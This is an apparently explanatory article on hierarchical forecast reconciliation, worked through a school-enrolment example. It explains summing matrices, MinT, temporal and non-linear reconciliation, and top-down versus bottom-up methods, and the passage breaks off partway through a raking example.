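# Hierarchical forecast reconciliation: combining demographic forecasts of totals with series-level algorithmic forecasts

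## What it means for forecasts to add up

Forecast reconciliation means adjusting separately made forecasts so that the forecasts of the parts sum to the forecast of the whole. Statisticians developed it mainly for business and economic data, but the need for it arises wherever one office forecasts a total while another office, or software, forecasts the parts.

Take a region with two school districts, A and B. The region's demographers, who work from births and the ages of the children already living there, expect 1,000 primary pupils next year. The districts run a forecasting algorithm on their own past enrolments and get 620 pupils for A and 440 for B, which makes 1,060. Every primary pupil in the region attends school in one district or the other, so next year's actual district counts will add up exactly to the regional count, but the district forecasts add up to 60 more than the regional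 forecast.

The figures in this example are invented, but the situation is common. The Weldon Cooper Center's *2026 Statewide School Enrollment Projection Methodology* (2026) describes how demographers in Virginia project enrollment for the state and for each of its 131 school divisions, then adjust the division figures so that they add up to the state total.

The region and its districts form a *hierarchy*: a set of series (a series is one quantity recorded over time) in which some are sums of others. The districts are the *bottom series*, the most detailed ones, from which the rest follow by addition. A *base forecast* is a forecast of one series before anyone has adjusted it, so the example has three. The *gap* is the sum of the forecasts of the parts minus the forecast of the total, here 620 + 440 − 1,000 = 60. Forecasts are *coherent* when they add up as the data do, and *reconciliation*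 means adjusting base forecasts until every gap is zero. (Demographers also use "coherent" for forecasts of subgroups, such as men's and women's death rates, that do not drift apart over time. That is a different idea.)

A total can often be split in more than one way. The region could count its pupils by district and also by age, as infants and juniors. Neither split is nested within the other, so the hierarchy is called *grouped*. Its bottom series are the four combinations of district and age band, such as infants in district A. With the two districts, the two age bands and the region, it has nine series. Five of these are sums, so the forecasts can fail to add up in five ways, compared with one in the simple example.

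Coherence alone does not make forecasts accurate. Forecasts of 900 for A and 100 for B would add up to the demographers' 1,000 but would be very inaccurate.

### The summing matrix and the general form

A small piece of matrix notation covers nearly every method in the field. Write $b_A$ and $b_B$ for the pupils in the two districts and $y$ for the full list of series, region first. Then

$$
y=\begin{bmatrix} \text{Region}\\ \text{A}\\ \text{B}\end{bmatrix}
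=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{S}
\begin{bmatrix} b_A\\ b_B\end{bmatrix}.
$$

The *summing matrix* $S$ has a row for every series and a column for every bottom-level series. Its top row adds the two districts to get the region, and each of the other rows copies one district. A larger hierarchy needs a larger $S$, still made of ones and zeros.

Now put the base forecasts into a list in the same order, $\hat y = (1000,\ 620,\ 440)$. Linear reconciliation is any calculation of the form

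$$
\tilde y = S\,G\,\hat y ,
$$

where $\tilde y$ holds the reconciled forecasts. It runs in two steps. The matrix $G$, with two rows and three columns here, turns the three base forecasts into two new district forecasts. Then $S$ adds those up. Because the last step is always a summation, the result is coherent whatever numbers $G$ contains. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, pointed out that all the hierarchical methods then in existence had this form and differed only in $G$ (which they wrote as $P$).

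One restriction on $G$ is standard. If the base forecasts happen to add up already, reconciliation should leave them alone, which in symbols requires $GS = I$, the identity matrix. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, build on this condition because it also protects against bias: base forecasts that are right on average stay right on average after the adjustment. In the example it leaves very little freedom. Each row of $G$ comes down to a single unknown number, $g_A$ for district A and $g_B$ for district B, and the reconciled forecasts are

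$$
\tilde b_A = 620 - 60\,g_A,\qquad
\tilde b_B = 440 - 60\,g_B,\qquad
\text{Region} = 1000 + 60\,(1-g_A-g_B).
$$

So a method that meets the condition only has to decide how much of the 60-pupil difference to take off A, how much to take off B, and how much to add to the region's total. Bottom-up forecasting takes nothing off A or B, which keeps the district forecasts and raises the region's to 1,060. The "optimal" methods choose the amounts from what forecasters know or assume about the errors in each forecast. Top-down forecasting, which keeps the region's 1,000 and splits it in fixed proportions, is the familiar method that doesn't meet the condition.

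### How the two kinds of forecast work

The demographers' basic tool is the *cohort-component method*, which follows known people as they age. It starts from an accounting identity, which Alexander and Alkema (2021), in *A Bayesian cohort component projection model to estimate adult populations*, put at the centre of all such methods:

$$
\text{population now} = \text{population a year ago} + (\text{births}-\text{deaths}) + (\text{arrivals}-\text{departures}).
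$$

Demographers apply it to each age group separately. Next year's seven-year-olds are this year's six-year-olds, minus the few who die or move away, plus those who arrive. Births add only to the youngest group.

Forecasters can track school classes in the same way. The Weldon Cooper Center divides each grade's enrolment by that of the grade below a year earlier, and divides each kindergarten class by the number of births in the school division five years before. A ratio above one means that more children joined the class than left it. The Center then multiplies this year's classes and past births by recent ratios to forecast next year's classes.

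Suppose the region has 1,010 primary pupils today. The 155 children in the top class will leave. There were 160 births in the region five years ago, and lately seven in eight children born there have entered its schools, so the demographers expect 140 new entrants. They allow for five more children moving in than moving out. Their forecast is therefore 1,010 − 155 + 140 + 5 = 1,000 pupils.

Series-level methods forecast from the numbers alone, so they work the same way whether a series counts children or paper plates. *Exponential smoothing* takes a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step back in time; fuller versions also carry forward a trend and a seasonal pattern. *ARIMA* (autoregressive integrated moving average) usually predicts the next change in the series from recent changes and recent forecast errors. *Gradient boosting*, a machine-learning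 method, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Forecasters tend to train it on many series at once, so that a pattern shared by fifty districts can improve the forecast for another.

For the two districts, a method that simply extends the recent trend is enough:

| | Two years ago | Last year | This year | Next year (base forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
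| District A | 560 | 580 | 600 | 620, algorithm |
| District B | 350 | 380 | 410 | 440, algorithm |
| Region | 910 | 960 | 1,010 | 1,000, demographers |

The region grew by 50 pupils this year. Suppose 165 children entered, 135 left from the top class, and 20 more moved in than moved out. The algorithm in effect repeats that growth, while the demographers expect a fall of 10. The difference of 60 has three sources. The entering class will be 25 smaller, the leaving class will be 20 larger, and the demographers assume net arrivals will fall by 15.

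The first two items, 45 pupils, are children whom registrars and schools have already counted but who do not appear in the districts' enrolment totals. Including such children is a major strength of a demographic forecast, and it matters most when a trend is about to turn. State-funded secondary schools in England had been growing by around 2% a year from 2018, but the Department for Education's *National pupil projections* (2026) forecasts that they will lose 249,000 pupils between 2026 and 2030, as the smaller year groups born after 2013 move up from primary school. An algorithm that extended the earlier growth would have missed the turn. The advantage shrinks at longer horizons. Children who will start school within five years have already been born, but beyond that, as the Pennsylvania Department of Education warns its districts, forecasts for the lower grades depend on projected births,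 which have errors of their own.

The remaining 15 pupils are different. If district B is growing because builders are finishing a large estate there, the algorithm's enrolment data already reflect the new families, and the demographers' cautious migration figure may well be too low. Demographic methods are weakest at forecasting local migration. Alexander and Alkema note that migration is usually a larger share of the population in a region than in a whole country and is harder to estimate there, and that regional data are more volatile. The factors that Pennsylvania lists as upsetting a district's projection are all local too: a private school opening or closing, a jump or slump in home building, or a shift in migration.

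The algorithm, though, has no direct information about the estate. New housing affects its forecast only after the children have enrolled, and it will keep adding 30 pupils a year to district B after the last house has sold. A planner with a list of building permits could beat both forecasts. This is one reason English local authorities make their own pupil forecasts from local information such as movement between authorities, as the Department for Education (2018) explained when distinguishing them from its national projections.

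### Why gaps arise and what they cost

The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the expected value given the available information, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) therefore conclude in *Hierarchical forecasting* that ideal forecasts of every series add up without adjustment if they all use the same information. When forecasts don't add up, they rest on different information, or the models fall short of the ideal, or both.

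In the example, the gap comes from information that the demographers take from the births register. Extending the region's own totals of 910, 960 and 1,010 by the same straight-line method gives 1,060, which leaves no gap.

Imperfect models can also produce forecasts that don't add up, even when one office makes them all from the same dataset. The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* works through three simulated products, one with a trend, one with a seasonal cycle and one with neither. Forecasting each product separately captures the trend and the cycle. In the total, both signals are so weak that the automatic procedure selects a method with no trend or season and forecasts a flat line, which doesn't match the sum of the three product forecasts.

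In large organisations both causes usually operate together, because different people make the forecasts. Li and colleagues describe the typical arrangement, in which each regional team forecasts its own area while a central office projects the national total. In England, for example, local authorities send in forecasts of their pupil numbers, and the Department for Education makes its own national projections. The local forecasts add up to a different national figure from the Department's. In its *Data set from School capacity*, the Department attributes the difference to method and timing.

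Forecasts that don't add up cause harm when related decisions rest on different numbers. According to *Forecasting school enrollments in the Australian Capital Territory* (Shen, Raymer and Hendy, 2024), school systems use enrolment forecasts for budgets, staffing, buildings, equipment and transport, and errors in either direction are expensive. Suppose the region sets its teaching budget on 1,000 pupils while the districts prepare rooms for 1,060. At 30 children to a class, the districts will open two classrooms without a budgeted teacher. The Department for Education bases capital funding for new school places mainly on data from local authorities, including their own pupil forecasts, according to its *Local authority pupil planning areas guidance*. An authority that forecasts too high therefore has a claim to funding for places that the national projection may not support.

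A gap also shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. Next year's counts must add up, so the absolute errors of the three base forecasts will total at least 60 pupils. If the region turns out to have 1,000 pupils, all of that error is in the district forecasts; if it has 1,060, it may all be in the demographers' forecast. Reconciliation can therefore improve accuracy as well as make the forecasts add up, because a sensible $G$ closes most of the gap by adjusting the forecasts that deserve the least trust. It is less clear how much of the improvement in published studies comes from the adding-up rule itself. Nguyen and colleagues point out that reconciliation also pools forecasts made from different information, and that most of the existing evidence cannot separate the two effects.

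### From one level to every level

The idea of making estimates balance is older than the forecasting literature. In 1942 Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade worked out how to measure the precision of the components of the national accounts, and later economists built on their approach to make the accounts balance. Forecasters long used a simpler method. They forecast at one level, then added up or divided out to get the others, and argued over which level to choose. Hyndman and colleagues report that Grunfeld and Griliches (1960) favoured the total because detailed data contain more errors, while Orcutt and co-workers (1968) favoured the detail because adding up destroys information. Studies of company earnings and telephone demand in the 1970s supported forecasting the detail. In the 2011 journal version of their paper, Hyndman and colleagues removed the need to choose. They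 proposed forecasting every series at every level, treating all the forecasts as noisy readings of the bottom series, and fitting the bottom series by least squares, the ordinary method of fitting a regression. Their general theory required a covariance matrix (a table of how large a set of errors are and how they move together) of the errors that arise from incoherence. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization* (Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, 2019) showed that this matrix cannot be estimated in practice. Its method, called MinT for "minimum trace", instead uses the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' own errors, which can be estimated from past forecasts and outcomes, and chooses $G$ to minimise the total expected squared error of the reconciled forecasts. *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and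 colleagues, 2024) reviews the field, including applications in energy, tourism, retail and demography.

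## Fitting a demographic forecast and series-level forecasts into one hierarchy

The 60-pupil gap is a disagreement about next year only if the regional and district forecasts measure the same thing. They do in this example, because the demographers worked directly from pupils already in school. But most demographic forecasts are of people, so a planner has to convert them to the unit the districts use before putting them at the top of a hierarchy.

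### From people to pupils

Suppose the demographers had published only a population forecast of 1,250 children of primary age. Some of those children will go to private schools, learn at home or attend school outside the region. If 80% enrol in the two districts, the region will have 1,250 × 0.80 = 1,000 pupils.

The enrolment rate is also a forecast, and any error in it carries into the total. If 82% enrol, the region will have 1,025 pupils even if the population forecast is exactly right. When the two errors are independent, their percentage variances roughly add, so typical errors of 1% in the population and 2.5% in the rate give a typical error of √(1² + 2.5²) ≈ 2.7% in the total, or 27 pupils. A planner who used only the population forecast's 1% error would expect an error of 10 pupils and would give the total far too much weight in the reconciliation.

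Enrolment rates also vary with age, so it is safer to multiply each age group's population by its own rate and then add the results. If five-year-olds enrol at a higher rate than ten-year-olds, several large young year groups will raise the overall rate even if the rate at each age stays the same, and a fixed rate of 0.80 would miss that increase.

Dividing this year's pupils by this year's children to estimate the enrolment rate makes the demographic total depend on this year's pupil count, which the district forecasts also use. An unusual year then shifts both in the same direction, so the gap between the demographic total and the sum of the district forecasts can be small even when both are wrong.

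### Definitions, boundaries and dates

Population statistics usually count people where they live, while schools count the children who attend. Children who live in one district and go to school in another change the district figures, but they change the regional total only if they cross the region's outer boundary.

Highland Council's *School roll forecasts* page describes data that can separate the two. Doctors' registrations show how many preschool children live in each catchment area, and the school census shows where current pupils live and which schools they attend. A planner can use such records to estimate shares, for example that A's schools take 95% of the pupils living in A and 10% of those living in B, and apply those shares to a forecast of residents.

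The forecasts also need to cover the same pupils and areas. The Department for Education's national projections include pupils up to age 15 at the start of the academic year, in most types of school, so a local series that includes sixth-formers will not add up to them. When boundaries change, a series jumps unless someone rebuilds the old counts for the new areas, and an algorithm may fit the jump as a trend.

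A mid-year population forecast gives ages on 30 June, but an English school year group is based on age on 31 August. For the six primary year groups, the mid-year figure therefore wrongly leaves out four-year-olds who turn five in July or August and includes ten-year-olds who turn eleven in those months. If births are spread evenly over the year, the correction is a sixth of the difference between the two age groups. With 168 four-year-olds and 192 ten-year-olds, the mid-year figure is four children too high. It will be too low once four-year-olds outnumber ten-year-olds.

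The demographic and series-level forecasts do not need to use data from the same date, because reconciliation is meant to combine forecasts based on different information. The Department for Education's 2025 projections, for example, combined population projections based on mid-2022, birth registrations up to 2023 and a school census from January 2025. A district series that runs to January 2025 already reflects families that a mid-2022 projection could only assume.

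### Years, quarters and months

Demographic forecasts are usually annual, while the series below them may be monthly. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, treated the calendar as a hierarchy, with months as the bottom series and quarters and the year as sums of them. The summing matrix works as it does for the region and its districts. With monthly data, its top row is twelve ones, which add the months up to the year.

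This works for flows, such as births and deaths, which accumulate over the year. Pupils on roll are a stock, so adding twelve monthly rolls would count each child up to twelve times. The software that Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026) present in *FoReco and FoRecoML* therefore also lets the annual figure be an average or the first or last value. If the official roll is January's, the top row of the matrix has a one under January and zeros elsewhere.

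To use the method, a forecaster builds the annual series from the monthly one, forecasts each level separately and then reconciles the forecasts. In the original version, the "years" run backwards from the latest observation. If the data stop in March, each year runs from April to March and will not match a calendar-year demographic forecast, so the forecaster must end the series where the demographers' year ends.

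A demographic forecast often comes with no record of past errors. For such cases Athanasopoulos and his co-authors proposed *structural scaling*, which assumes that each figure's error variance is proportional to the number of bottom-level periods it covers. Suppose demographers forecast 150 births for the year, and a quarterly model gives 39, 42, 43 and 38, a total of 162. The year gets a variance of 4 and each quarter gets 1. Reconciliation divides the 12-birth difference in the same proportions, raising the year by 6 to 156 and lowering each quarter by 1.5.

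The gains in their tests were large, but they transfer poorly to this setting. On 1,428 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition, with exponential smoothing at every level, Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that structural scaling cut the average error of the annual forecasts by 25% and that of the monthly forecasts by 4%. Adding up the monthly forecasts was enough to cut the annual error by 20%. The annual models were weak because each was fitted to only a handful of annual observations. A cohort-component forecast doesn't have this problem because it draws on births and ages instead. With ARIMA forecasts of the 756 quarterly series, structural scaling made the quarterly figures 5.5% less accurate.

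Districts and quarters can be combined in a *cross-temporal* hierarchy, in which forecasts must add up across areas and over time. Reconciling the two dimensions one after the other may not work, because the second adjustment can undo the first. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, give a procedure that alternates between the two adjustments until the forecasts add up in both dimensions, and a formula that reconciles both at once.

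### Choosing the splits

A simple tree of region and districts is enough when people make decisions by area and the demographic forecast is a single total. Splitting by age brings in the demographers' best information, since they know the size of each year group. Splitting by sex helps with deaths, because men and women die at different rates, but for pupils it would double the number of series and probably add nothing. Splitting deaths by cause separates trends that move in different directions, but the series break whenever the coding of causes changes. Each split also makes the bottom series smaller and noisier, and adds error variances to estimate.

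Often no one has forecast the full cross-classification. The demographers may have infants and juniors for the region, and the algorithm may have districts A and B, with no figures for infants in A. There is then no set of bottom series from which every other series follows by plain addition. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto deal with this by writing the hierarchy as a list of equations instead of a summing matrix:

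$$
\text{Region}-\text{A}-\text{B}=0,\qquad \text{Region}-\text{infants}-\text{juniors}=0 .
$$

Reconciliation then finds the smallest adjustment that satisfies both.

Adding a split of the total can change the reconciled forecast even when the split brings no new information. With three series and equal weights, the 60-pupil gap divides into three parts of 20, and the regional total is 1,020. If the demographers' forecasts of 470 infants and 530 juniors, which sum to their total of 1,000, are added with equal weights, the regional total falls to 1,015 because the demographers' opinion is in effect counted three times. The remedy is to use weights that account for the errors these three forecasts share.

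An unbalanced hierarchy can cause the same problem by accident. If district B has only one school, the school and the district are the same series, and listing both would count that forecast twice.

### Why rates do not add up

This year, 600 of the 800 children living in district A attend its schools, a rate of 0.75. In B it is 410 of 460, or 0.89. The regional rate is 1,010 / 1,260 = 0.80. It is neither the sum of the district rates nor their simple average, 0.82, but a mean weighted by the number of children:

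$$
r = \frac{P_A}{P_A+P_B}\,r_A+\frac{P_B}{P_A+P_B}\,r_B .
$$

If the populations $P_A$ and $P_B$ are known, the weights are fixed numbers that can replace the 1s in the top row of the summing matrix, and the ordinary methods apply. Using this year's weights for next year is often good enough. For example, if A falls to 770 children and B rises to 480 while the district rates stay the same, the old weights underestimate the region's pupils by about three. But if the populations are themselves forecasts that reconciliation may change, the constraint multiplies one unknown by another and is no longer linear. Taking logarithms turns each rate into a simple difference, but the constraint is still not linear because the pupils in A and B no longer add up in logarithms.

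A planner who needs only consistent figures can avoid the problem by reconciling the pupils, reconciling the children and dividing one by the other. That discards any separate forecast of the rate. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, keep it. Their method looks for the set of numbers $z$ that satisfies every constraint, sums and ratios alike, while staying as close as possible to the base forecasts $\hat y$:

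$$
\min_z\ (z-\hat y)'\,W^{-1}(z-\hat y)\quad\text{subject to } g(z)=0 .
$$

Here $W$ is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, and $g(z)=0$ represents all the constraints. The solution has no general formula, so a computer finds it by repeated approximation.

The choice of $W$ matters more than usual because rates and counts have different units. For example, forecasts of 1,060 pupils, 1,250 children and a rate of 0.80 are inconsistent, because 0.80 × 1,250 = 1,000. With equal weights, the method raises the rate to 0.848 and leaves the counts almost unchanged, because a change of 0.048 in the rate is numerically much smaller than a change of 60 in the number of pupils. Dividing each squared adjustment by the error variance of its series removes this dependence on units.

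With plain sums, moving the forecasts to the nearest point that adds up never increases their total squared distance from the outcome, measured with the same weights. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the possible outcomes form a flat surface. With ratios the surface is curved, and the guarantee can fail. Girolimetto and his co-authors prove that error must still fall when the outcomes lie on the boundary of a bowl-shaped (convex) region and the base forecast lies outside it, as do Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*. In that case, the nearest boundary point is closer than the base forecast to every possible outcome. If the base forecast lies inside the region, moving it to the nearest boundary point can take it farther from the outcome.

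Good forecasts can easily fall inside the curve. Suppose a quantity will be 1 or 3 with equal chance. The best separate forecasts of the quantity and its square are their averages, 2 and 5, but the square of 2 is 4, so the pair lies inside the curve. Nespoli and colleagues show by the same reasoning that the best separate forecasts of a quantity and its square never lie outside it.

A ratio is neither bowl-shaped nor dome-shaped, so this guarantee does not cover rates. Girolimetto and colleagues prove a second result that does. A flat sheet halfway between the base and reconciled forecasts separates the outcomes closer to one from those closer to the other. The result uses the distance from the reconciled forecast to the nearest point where the curved surface crosses this sheet. If the outcome is within that distance of the reconciled forecast, reconciliation has reduced the error. Other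 things equal, the distance is larger when the base forecasts are further from consistent and the surface is flatter. In their simulations of a ratio, reconciliation brought the forecasts closer to the truth at least 79% of the time in every setting.

The curvature hardly matters for enrolment, because a linear approximation misses only the product of the errors in the rate and the number of children. If the rate is off by 0.02 and the number of children by 12.5, the approximation misses a quarter of a pupil. The curvature matters more for small areas, where both errors may be 20%.

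When the figures don't strictly have to agree, Nespoli and colleagues suggest testing whether to reconcile them. The forecaster draws many possible outcomes from the forecast distribution, moves each onto the curved surface, and reconciles only if a large enough share of the moved outcomes lie closer to the reconciled forecast than to the base forecast. The test depends on a realistic forecast distribution, and in their trials it became less reliable as the data grew noisier.

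Girolimetto and colleagues forecast male deaths, populations and death rates for the United States and its nine census divisions. The base forecasts of the rates came from the Lee–Carter model, in which death rates at all ages follow one shared index over time. Reconciliation with an estimated covariance matrix cut the error of the rates by 52% one year ahead, but dividing the forecast deaths by the forecast population cut it by 50%, so most of that gain came from replacing weak rate forecasts. Over horizons up to ten years, reconciliation improved accuracy by 8%, while dividing gave no improvement. For Australian unemployment rates, reconciliation improved accuracy by around 2 to 3% when the weights came from each series' error variance, but equal weights made the rates 12% less accurate at 24 months.

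### Mistakes and how they show

Before comparing forecasts, a planner should add up the past outcomes of the individual series and compare the sum with the recorded total for each year. If the definitions match, the two differ only by rounding. Li, Zhou and Pitt (2026), in *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models*, ran this check on monthly and annual counts of US deaths and found differences that were typically no greater than five.

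| What the planner sees | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Past outcomes miss by a similar amount, with the same sign, every year | The total and the parts count different people | Convert one of them, or add the missing group as a series |
| A gap in past outcomes opens in one year and stays | A boundary or counting rule changed | Rebuild the earlier figures |
| The gap in outcomes changes sign as large and small year groups pass through | Ages refer to different dates | Shift the age groups to the school's date |
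| The annual figure is about twelve times a monthly one, for a stock | Someone summed the monthly rolls | Use an average or a single month |
| Two series have identical histories | A parent has only one child in the tree | Delete one of them |
| Past outcomes add up, but forecasts keep missing in the same direction | A forecast is biased | Correct that forecast before reconciling |

The persistent gap is the most dangerous because reconciliation hides it. Suppose that the demographers' 1,000 covers only children who live in the region, and that 20 pupils travel in from outside every year. The comparable total is 1,020, and the true gap is 40. With equal weights, reconciling without first correcting the total gives a regional forecast of 1,020 instead of 1,033, and the forecast will stay about 13 pupils lower every year while those 20 pupils keep travelling in.

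## Bottom-up, top-down and middle-out methods

The oldest way to close the 60-pupil gap is to keep the forecasts for one level of the hierarchy and derive the others from them. Forecasters call this bottom-up, top-down or middle-out forecasting, depending on which level they keep.

### Bottom-up

A bottom-up forecaster forecasts each district and adds the results. With the series in the order region, A, B, the matrix is

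$$
G=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}.
$$

The zeros in the first column multiply the demographers' forecast of 1,000, so it has no effect. The other columns copy 620 and 440, and $S$ adds them to make 1,060. If the demographers changed their forecast to 900, the total would still be 1,060.

The bottom-up method keeps detail that would be lost by adding the series together before forecasting, but the bottom series can be noisy, according to OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of a forecasting textbook. When the district errors are independent, some of them cancel in the regional total. If each of the two district forecasts has a typical error of 20 pupils, the typical error of their sum is about 28 when the errors are independent and 40 when they always move together. The errors in A and B will probably move together, because neither district forecast takes account of the smaller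 class about to enter.

Oliveira and Ramos (2019) note in *Assessing the Performance of Hierarchical Forecasting Methods on the Retail Sector* that bottom-up forecasts are usually poor at the upper levels. Hyndman and colleagues cite a 1988 comparison in which Schwarzkopf and co-authors preferred bottom-up except where the lowest-level data were missing or unreliable. Bottom-up is the right choice when the districts have long, clean records and nobody has a regional forecast that uses information missing from those records, which is rarely the case for a planner with a births-based forecast.

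Forecasts for very small series can be negative. For example, a falling trend in a tiny school can produce a forecast of minus two pupils, which would reduce the district's total. The bottom-up function in FoReco, the software by Girolimetto and colleagues, can set negative forecasts to zero or round forecasts before adding them up.

### Top-down and the choice of shares

A top-down forecaster starts from the regional forecast and splits it using shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ that add to one:

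$$
G=\begin{bmatrix}p_A&0&0\\p_B&0&0\end{bmatrix}.
$$

The zeros now remove the district forecasts, which affect the result only if the forecaster uses them to set the shares. If the shares come from the district forecasts, $p_A$ = 620/1,060 = 0.585 and $p_B$ = 440/1,060 = 0.415. The result is 584.9 pupils for A, 415.1 for B and 1,000 for the region.

Shares can also come from past data, and OTexts describes two common formulas. *Average historical shares* work out A's share of the region in each past year and average those shares. *Share of average totals* divides A's average enrolment by the region's average enrolment, which gives more weight to years with more pupils:

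$$
p_A=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{y_{A,t}}{y_t}
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
p_A=\frac{\sum_t y_{A,t}}{\sum_t y_t}.
$$

For the two districts, the methods give:

| Source of the shares | A's share | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average historical shares | 60.5% | 604.5 | 395.5 |
| Share of average totals | 60.4% | 604.2 | 395.8 |
| This year's shares | 59.4% | 594.1 | 405.9 |
| Forecast shares | 58.5% | 584.9 | 415.1 |

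The two historical formulas give nearly the same forecasts, but both sets are odd. District B has grown by 30 pupils a year to 410, yet it would lose about 14. District A has grown more slowly, yet it would gain about four. This happens because B's share of the region has risen from 38.5% to 40.6% in two years, and averaging over those years gives B a smaller share than it has now. According to OTexts, this is why top-down forecasts with historical shares tend to be less accurate at the lower levels than bottom-up forecasts.

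Forecast shares capture changes in the districts' shares to the extent that the district forecasts do. In a hierarchy with more levels, the forecaster applies them one level at a time, multiplying a school's share of its district by the district's share of the region. Forecast shares tend to work better than historical shares, and OTexts' software uses them by default.

Demographers often extend the trend in the share itself. Leddy (2013), in *Methods for Calculating 5-Year Age Group Population Estimates by Sex*, describes how the US Census Bureau does this for provinces and districts of other countries. Under its *shift-share* method, a province with 10% of the national population at one census and 11% at the next, ten years later, gets 12% after ten more years. The same rule would give district B 41.7% next year, or 416.6 pupils, close to the forecast-share figure. Over long periods, a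 straight line can give impossible results. A province whose share fell from 4% to 2% between censuses would have a projected population of zero at the next one and a negative population after that. Leddy suggests capping growth rates or replacing the line with an S-shaped logistic curve that flattens as the share approaches a set limit.

Top-down forecasting suits cases where the total is much easier to forecast than the parts and the shares are steady or predictable. It is also useful for very small counts. If a village records 0, 1, 0 and 2 deaths in successive years, no algorithm can find a trend, and the village's long-run share of a good county forecast is probably the best available forecast.

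### Why top-down forecasts can be biased

Suppose the base forecasts are 1,000 for the region, 550 for A and 450 for B, and that each is right on average. They already add up, but splitting the 1,000 by A's historical share of 60.4% changes the district forecasts to 604 and 396. The split alone makes A's forecast 54 pupils too high on average.

Other fixed shares do not solve the problem. A share of 55% would be right here but wrong in a year when the districts should expect 600 and 400. In matrix terms,

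$$
GS=\begin{bmatrix}p_A&p_A\\p_B&p_B\end{bmatrix},
$$

which is never the identity matrix, whatever the shares. Hyndman and colleagues conclude that top-down forecasting can never guarantee unbiased results. A fixed share can still be right in a particular year, by luck or good judgement, if it equals the share that the district should expect that year.

Forecast shares avoid the most obvious form of the problem, because they leave 550 and 450 unchanged when the total is 1,000. *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (2020) notes that they can still introduce bias, because a share is a ratio and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the true figures will be 600 for A and 400 for B, the demographers forecast the total of 1,000 exactly, and A's forecast is always 600. B's forecast is 300 or 500 with equal chance, so it is also right on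 average. Scaling the forecasts to the total gives A either 667 or 545 pupils, an average of 606 instead of 600.

That bias is six pupils when B's forecast misses by 25%, and about one when it misses by 10%. For districts with hundreds of pupils, it matters much less than the drift in historical shares, which changed the forecast for A by about 20 pupils in the table above. For villages, where errors of 25% are common, the bias is worth checking against past outcomes.

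### Middle-out

The region and its districts have no middle level, but they gain one if a state sits above them. Suppose the state's other region has a demographic forecast of 1,400 pupils, and its districts, C and D, have forecasts of 900 and 600. A middle-out forecaster keeps the two regional forecasts, adds them to get the state, and splits each between its districts. With the series in the order state, two regions, A, B, C, D, and with forecast shares,

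$$
G=\begin{bmatrix}
0&0.585&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0.415&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0.6&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0.4&0&0&0&0
\end{bmatrix}.
$$

A and B again get 584.9 and 415.1 pupils, C gets 840, D gets 560, and the state gets 2,400. If a state office had forecast 2,500, that figure would not affect these forecasts.

Middle-out forecasting is the natural choice when the best information is at an intermediate level, for example when regional demographers know about local births and housing but the state office only extrapolates a total. Below that level, it has the same bias as top-down forecasting because it splits forecasts the same way.

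OTexts restricts middle-out to strict hierarchies. In a grouped structure, forecasting the number of infants in district A as a share of the district forecast will usually give a different result from forecasting it as a share of the regional infant forecast. Demographers deal with this by raking, described below.

### Controlling is top-down reconciliation

Statistical offices rarely use the phrase "top-down". They make detailed local projections, add them up, and multiply every one by the factor that brings the sum to an official total. Demographers call this *controlling*, and the official total is the control. For district A,

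$$
620\times\frac{1000}{1060}=1000\times\frac{620}{1060}=584.9 .
$$

The left side is controlling and the right side is top-down forecasting with forecast shares. They are the same calculation.

Controlling takes 5.7% off every district, or 35.1 pupils from A and 24.9 from B. That is correct if every district forecast is too high by the same percentage, as might happen when births have fallen evenly across the region. If half the gap exists because the algorithm overstates growth on B's new estate, that half should come off B alone. Controlling makes the same adjustment in both cases, because it splits the gap in proportion to the size of each forecast, regardless of how reliable each one is.

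The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) applies the procedure to population projections for England, repeating it for each projection year. ONS projects each local population by the cohort-component method and scales births, deaths and migration to the national projection. It leaves out moves within England because they add up to zero nationally. Births have a separate scaling factor for each combination of mother's age and child's sex. The scaled components still don't fully account for the change in the national population, partly because the national and local projections process them in a different order. ONS therefore also scales the local populations to the national figures for each age and sex. The next year's projection starts from these scaled populations, so an adjustment made in one year also affects later births and deaths.

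The US National Center for Education Statistics applies the same idea to pupils. Its *Projections of Education Statistics to 2030* projects enrolment in each state with a uniform method, then adjusts the results to agree with the national projection. Other offices can do the same with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Subnational Projections Toolkit (SPToolkit) Software*, a set of Excel workbooks with step-by-step guides. One workbook scales local populations, births, deaths and migration to match a higher-level projection. Another projects local totals along logistic curves before adjusting them to match a higher-level total, and a third handles tables of age by region.

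Rounding can stop the parts from adding up to the total. If an office splits 1,000 people equally between three areas and rounds each share to 333, the areas sum to 999. Leddy describes *progressive rounding*, which rounds the running total instead of each part. The running totals 333.3, 666.7 and 1,000 become 333, 667 and 1,000, so the areas get 333, 334 and 333.

### Raking a table with two sets of totals

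Scaling once is enough to match a single total. When forecasts must match totals for both districts and age bands, scaling to one set disturbs the match with the other, so forecasters alternate between the two until the table stops changing. Demographers call this *raking*, and statisticians call it iterative proportional fitting.

Suppose district A has 290 infants and 310 juniors this year, and district B has 210 infants and 200 juniors. For next year, the demographers expect 470 infants and 530 juniors across both districts, and the controlled district totals, rounded, are 585 for A and 415 for B.

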